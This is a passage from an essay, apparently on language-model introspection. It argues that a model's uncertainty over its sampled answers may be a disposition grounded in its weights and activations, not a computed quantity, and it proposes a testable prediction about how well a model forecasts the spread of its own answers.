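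This view is weakest for single-token answers, where the network's output contains the whole distribution at a temperature of 1, and much more plausible for longer ones. In the first section's example, where two of the three possible openings lead to Paris, the network computes the probability of each opening before producing the first token. It need not compute Paris's total probability of 0.60, which requires working out where each opening leads and adding the probabilities of the two that lead to Paris. Sampling can therefore reveal the 0.60 even if no part of the network represented it.

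If the view is right, a successful probe may recover a quantity that the model never computes. A failed self-forecast would mean that the model had failed to compute a consequence of its own weights, much as someone who knows all the rules of chess may fail to see who will win from a given position. It would be misleading to say that the model is uncertain and can't detect its uncertainty, because there would not yet be any uncertainty to detect.

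But dispositions have a basis. A glass is fragile because of its thickness and its cracks, and someone who inspects these can predict whether it would break without dropping it. How much a model's answers vary likewise depends on its weights and on the activations that the prompt produces. A prediction based on those states would draw on whatever makes the answers vary, even if no single number for the variation existed beforehand. In Koriat's model of confidence, people similarly judge how often they would repeat an answer from the considerations behind their present choice, without looking up a stored figure. Those considerations come from the same pool as the ones behind future choices.

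The conditions for access therefore still apply, but their target is the basis of the disposition and not a ready-made measure of spread.

The view also implies a testable prediction. A model should forecast the spread of its answers best when the basis for them is in place before it starts to write, as when it has retrieved a name or settled on a topic. It should do worse when the answers diverge only after many tokens, even if the two sets of questions are equally difficult and their answers equally spread out. A forecaster that relied on difficulty would do equally well on both sets.
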